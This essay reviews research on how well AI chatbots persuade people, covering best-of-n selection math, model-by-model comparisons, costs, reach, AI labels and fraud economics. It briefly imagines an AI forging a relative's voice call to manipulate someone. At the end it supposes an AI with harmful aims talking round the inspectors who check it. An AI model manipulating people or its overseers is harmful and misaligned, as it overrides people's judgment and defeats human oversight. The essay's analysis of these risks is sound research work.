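Some inputs have nearly certain effects. If Maya got a call in her sister's voice saying that their mother had collapsed, she would almost certainly leave the house at once. An AI that forged the call would change her behaviour more reliably than most drugs could. But the call works because Maya already wants to help her mother, and it probably wouldn't work twice. Behaviour can also depend on inputs even if no input would produce certain behaviours. For example, there may be no call, true or false, that would make Maya stop caring about her mother.

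Even if a powerful input exists, the AI still has to find it. Engineers can often fool an image-recognition program by changing a picture in ways too small for a person to notice. They calculate the changes from the program's internal numbers, or they try thousands of versions on a program that doesn't remember earlier attempts. Nobody can read Maya's brain in that much detail, and she would remember the failed attempts.

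An AI also learns little about a person from one conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments in which the typical participant typed only 68 words. An assistant that handled someone's messages for years would know far more, but in the largest trials of tailored messages, using personal data made the messages little more persuasive.

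### Whether more capable AI is more persuasive

Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI can write many possible replies and choose the most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. We can estimate how much this helps if we assume that the effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve:

effect of the chosen reply = average effect + *r* × *s* × *z*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the effects, and *r* is the correlation between the AI's predictions and the true effects. The value of *z* is 1.54 for the best of ten replies, 3.24 for the best of 1,000 and 4.86 for the best of a million. The table shows the results if the average reply moves an opinion by 10 points and *s* is 2.

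| Replies to choose from | Effect with perfect predictions (*r* = 1) | Effect with rough predictions (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.7 | 14.9 |

If the effects of different replies follow a bell curve, even a system that always picked the best of a million would at most double the effect. Far stronger influence would require a different distribution, in which a few rare messages work enormously better than the rest. Such messages might exist, but a system that learned from ordinary conversations would have trouble recognising them, because it would have to predict an effect unlike any in those conversations.

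**Comparisons between models** give more direct evidence. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that the chatbots of early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. In another experiment, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements.

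Newer models were ahead by August 2025. Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper reports that four of them raised support for the same policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models' average effect was 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. (A technical fault left that advertisement blank, so the researchers adapted the figure from their earlier study.)

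Some of the gain may come from longer replies, not only from better models. The chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation in the earlier experiments and 614 in August. The instructions also differed. The earlier ones told the chatbots to use simple language and build rapport, while the later ones just told them to persuade or to rely on information. An effect of length would fit the finding that AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers limited it to human speed and length.

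In November 2025 the researchers tested another generation of models. The average effect was lower than in August on college fees and about the same on the minimum wage. But this time the chatbots always argued against what the participant already believed, so these results don't mean that the models had stopped improving. The researchers tested xAI's Grok 4 both times, so we can use it as a rough baseline. The table shows how many more percentage points each company's model added than Grok 4 did.

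| Company and models | College fees, August | College fees, November | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 3.8 |

All three companies' newer models gained 1 to 5 points on Grok 4. This suggests real progress within a few months, but the evidence is weak because the comparisons all use the same measurements of Grok 4. If Grok 4 happened to do badly in November, every other model would seem to have improved.

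Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are making models substantially more persuasive. But persuasiveness has grown much more slowly than capability. They note that between June 2024 and December 2025, the share of problems the best models could solve in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 1% to 41%. Later models have solved many more. Persuasion seems to have improved by several points over a similar period. Increasing model size also adds little. If each tenfold increase in computing power continued to add 1.6 points, doubling an effect of 10.6 points would take about four million times as much computing power.

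Models may have improved faster at mathematics than at persuasion partly because a computer can check many mathematical answers, so a model can practise without people. To learn what persuades, a model needs human reactions, which are slow to collect and vary a great deal. Simulated people are a doubtful substitute. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), nearly all the models tested changed a simulated voter's opinion more than half the time, and some small models were among the best. But the voter was another language model, so the result may not apply to people. A company with hundreds of millions of users has plenty of real reactions, and learning from them seems likelier to bring large gains than making models bigger.

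Existing models may also be more persuasive than experiments suggest, because researchers don't know the best way to instruct them. GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points when Chen and colleagues simply told it to persuade, but only 11.0 when they told it to rely on information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the information instruction (20.3 against 17.4). These results cast some doubt on the idea that presenting lots of facts is always the best way to change opinions. Across the conversations, urging people to do something, such as calling their state representative, was associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. But the AI may have urged action mainly on people who were already changing their minds.

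### What it costs to reach people

People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and most experiments pay them to receive it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations in their contest with human experts usually took 14 minutes of sustained typing, which is hard to get from people outside a paid survey.

Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot in 2025 by advertising one on Meta's platforms. They spent about $200 on advertisements that offered no payment, and 55 people wrote something to the chatbot. When they offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, fewer than one in 100, wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra supporters of a policy.

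The researchers estimated that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends on how much of each laboratory effect persists outside the laboratory. The researchers assumed that all of the chatbot effect would persist, but only 1% of the advertisement effect. That 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they had asked about advertisements, and the median was 14%. The table shows the cost per person persuaded under other assumptions.

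| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340 to $530 |

At the experts' median estimate, advertisements would be much cheaper than chatbots. Chen and colleagues reasonably chose 1% because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they could have applied the same caution to chatbots, since they found that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did. Newer models with larger effects would lower the cost of chatbots, though probably not enough to make them as cheap as advertisements.

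**Reach** limits the effect on a whole population in a simple way:

change in the population's average opinion = share of people reached × average effect on each of them

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, for mass persuasion, how many people are exposed to an AI can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose that 10% of a country's adults each have one persuasive conversation, and that 1.9 points of the effect remain months later, as in their follow-up. The country's average opinion would move by 0.19 points on a 100-point scale. If only 0.9% of adults had the conversation, as with the $1 offer, it would move by less than 0.02 points. Even an AI that permanently moved each person it talked to by 50 points would shift the average by only 5 points if it reached 10% of adults.

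The best reply is that AI companies no longer need to recruit anyone, because people already talk to chatbots for their own reasons. Altman said in October 2025 that about 10% of the world's population used ChatGPT each week. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that had reached 660 million users by 2020. According to its developers, sessions averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine in text conversations between people. If an assistant used by 60% of adults moved each of them by a lasting 1.9 points in the same direction, the national average would move by 1.1 points, which is about the immediate effect of an average campaign advertisement on the people who watch it. Daily conversations might have a larger effect, though nobody has shown that the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate.

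Altman told Cowen that he worries less about villains or a hostile AI than about one model that talks to the whole world and "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. No rival campaign would notice this influence and respond to it.

A company that deliberately steered its users would risk losing their trust. Altman said that if ChatGPT took money to recommend a worse hotel over a better one, the damage to its relationship with users would probably be catastrophic. But that risk would only deter a company if users were likely to find out, and in the bookshop experiment most shoppers couldn't tell which books the AI was promoting. Campaigns and fraudsters face a different obstacle, because they have to use messaging systems run by other companies, which can demand proof of identity and block them.

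### Whether people will learn to resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them, and listening would soon have stopped being worthwhile. Mercier thinks humans therefore evolved ways to check a message against what they already believe and to judge whether its source is competent and well-meaning. On his account, most mass persuasion fails, and when propaganda seems to succeed, its message is mainly what people were already inclined to think.

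Mercier's view allows for AI to persuade people. He accepts that good arguments change minds, and an AI can produce good arguments on almost any subject. His account predicts that AI will be most persuasive where people have weak opinions and little to lose, and much less persuasive where they would lose something by being wrong. The experiments fit this fairly well. AI easily changed ratings of government policies and the choice between similar books, but it didn't make shoppers value their book more than a dollar.

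The evidence on false claims fits Mercier's view less well. In the contest with human experts, participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A defender of Mercier could reasonably reply that few people know enough about, say, another country's housing policy to check a statistic about it. But this also means that vigilance offers little protection on subjects people know little about, and people often consult an AI about those subjects.

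**Labels** that identify AI messages might put people on their guard. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told an AI had written it, some were told a human expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. The effect was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance.

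An AI label might make a message slightly less persuasive, but it is very unlikely to remove most of the effect. Older participants responded less to messages labelled as AI than to those labelled as human, by about 3 points. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that in some studies, people rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But such ratings are a poor guide to whether a message changes people's minds.

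Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels make little difference because AI messages rely on facts and logic, which don't depend on who presents them. A label might weaken a story about personal experience more. For example, readers would have good reason to discount a restaurant review by an AI, which can't taste food. The researchers also chose policies that people rarely discuss, and their label didn't include the AI's purpose. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them reduces its effect, so a label might work better if it disclosed that aim as well as the author.

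**Competition** may protect people more than vigilance does. Nearly all the experiments gave participants one persuader arguing for one side. In an election, both sides can use AI, and the net change is then

(share reached by A × effect of A) − (share reached by B × effect of B)

If both sides reach 10% of the population with equally persuasive systems, the average doesn't move. If A's system is 20% more persuasive, the average moves towards A by about 0.04 points. A would gain five times as much by reaching twice as many people with the original system. This calculation adds the two effects together, although someone who hears both cases might respond differently from someone who hears only one.

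Equal access wouldn't make everyone equally powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides depend on the same few models, the companies that make them could favour one side by deciding which positions a model will argue for. In other settings there may be no opponent, since nobody pays to contradict an assistant's advice about which vacuum cleaner to buy.

### When small effects are enough

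Influence that is weak on average can still change an important outcome. Suppose 5 million people are about to vote in a referendum, and a campaign shows all of them an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. At the response rate that Chen and colleagues found, about 44,000 would take part. If the conversations win over 5% of them, the campaign gains about 2,200 votes. That could overturn a margin of up to 4,400 votes, or 0.09% of the total, if every convert would otherwise have voted the other way. Results are rarely that close, and the campaign couldn't know beforehand that this one would be, or that its opponents wouldn't do the same.

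Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. This shows some people think it is worth trying, but not that it has changed an election result.

Fraud needs even less average influence, because a fraudster doesn't care who falls for it. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of a conversation at about 5 cents. At that rate, 10,000 conversations cost about $500, which the fraudster more than recovers if one person hands over $2,000. By the standards of a drug trial, an AI that persuades one person in 10,000 has no detectable effect. Fraudsters have always looked for the few people who will believe them, but each conversation used to take up a human worker's time. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could remove this limit.

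It is also hard to predict who will be susceptible. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether the language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. As Burtell and Woodside recount, he became convinced that the model was sentient. Google had not designed it to persuade him of this, his supervisor dismissed the idea, and his job gave him more reason than most people to be sceptical.

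A case like his matters more if the person guards something valuable. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI with harmful aims could persuade the people responsible for checking it. If each of 100 inspectors had an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would give in would be 63%. Requiring two inspectors to agree on each decision would reduce the risk per decision from 1% to 0.01%, but only if an argument that persuaded one were no more likely than usual to persuade the other.
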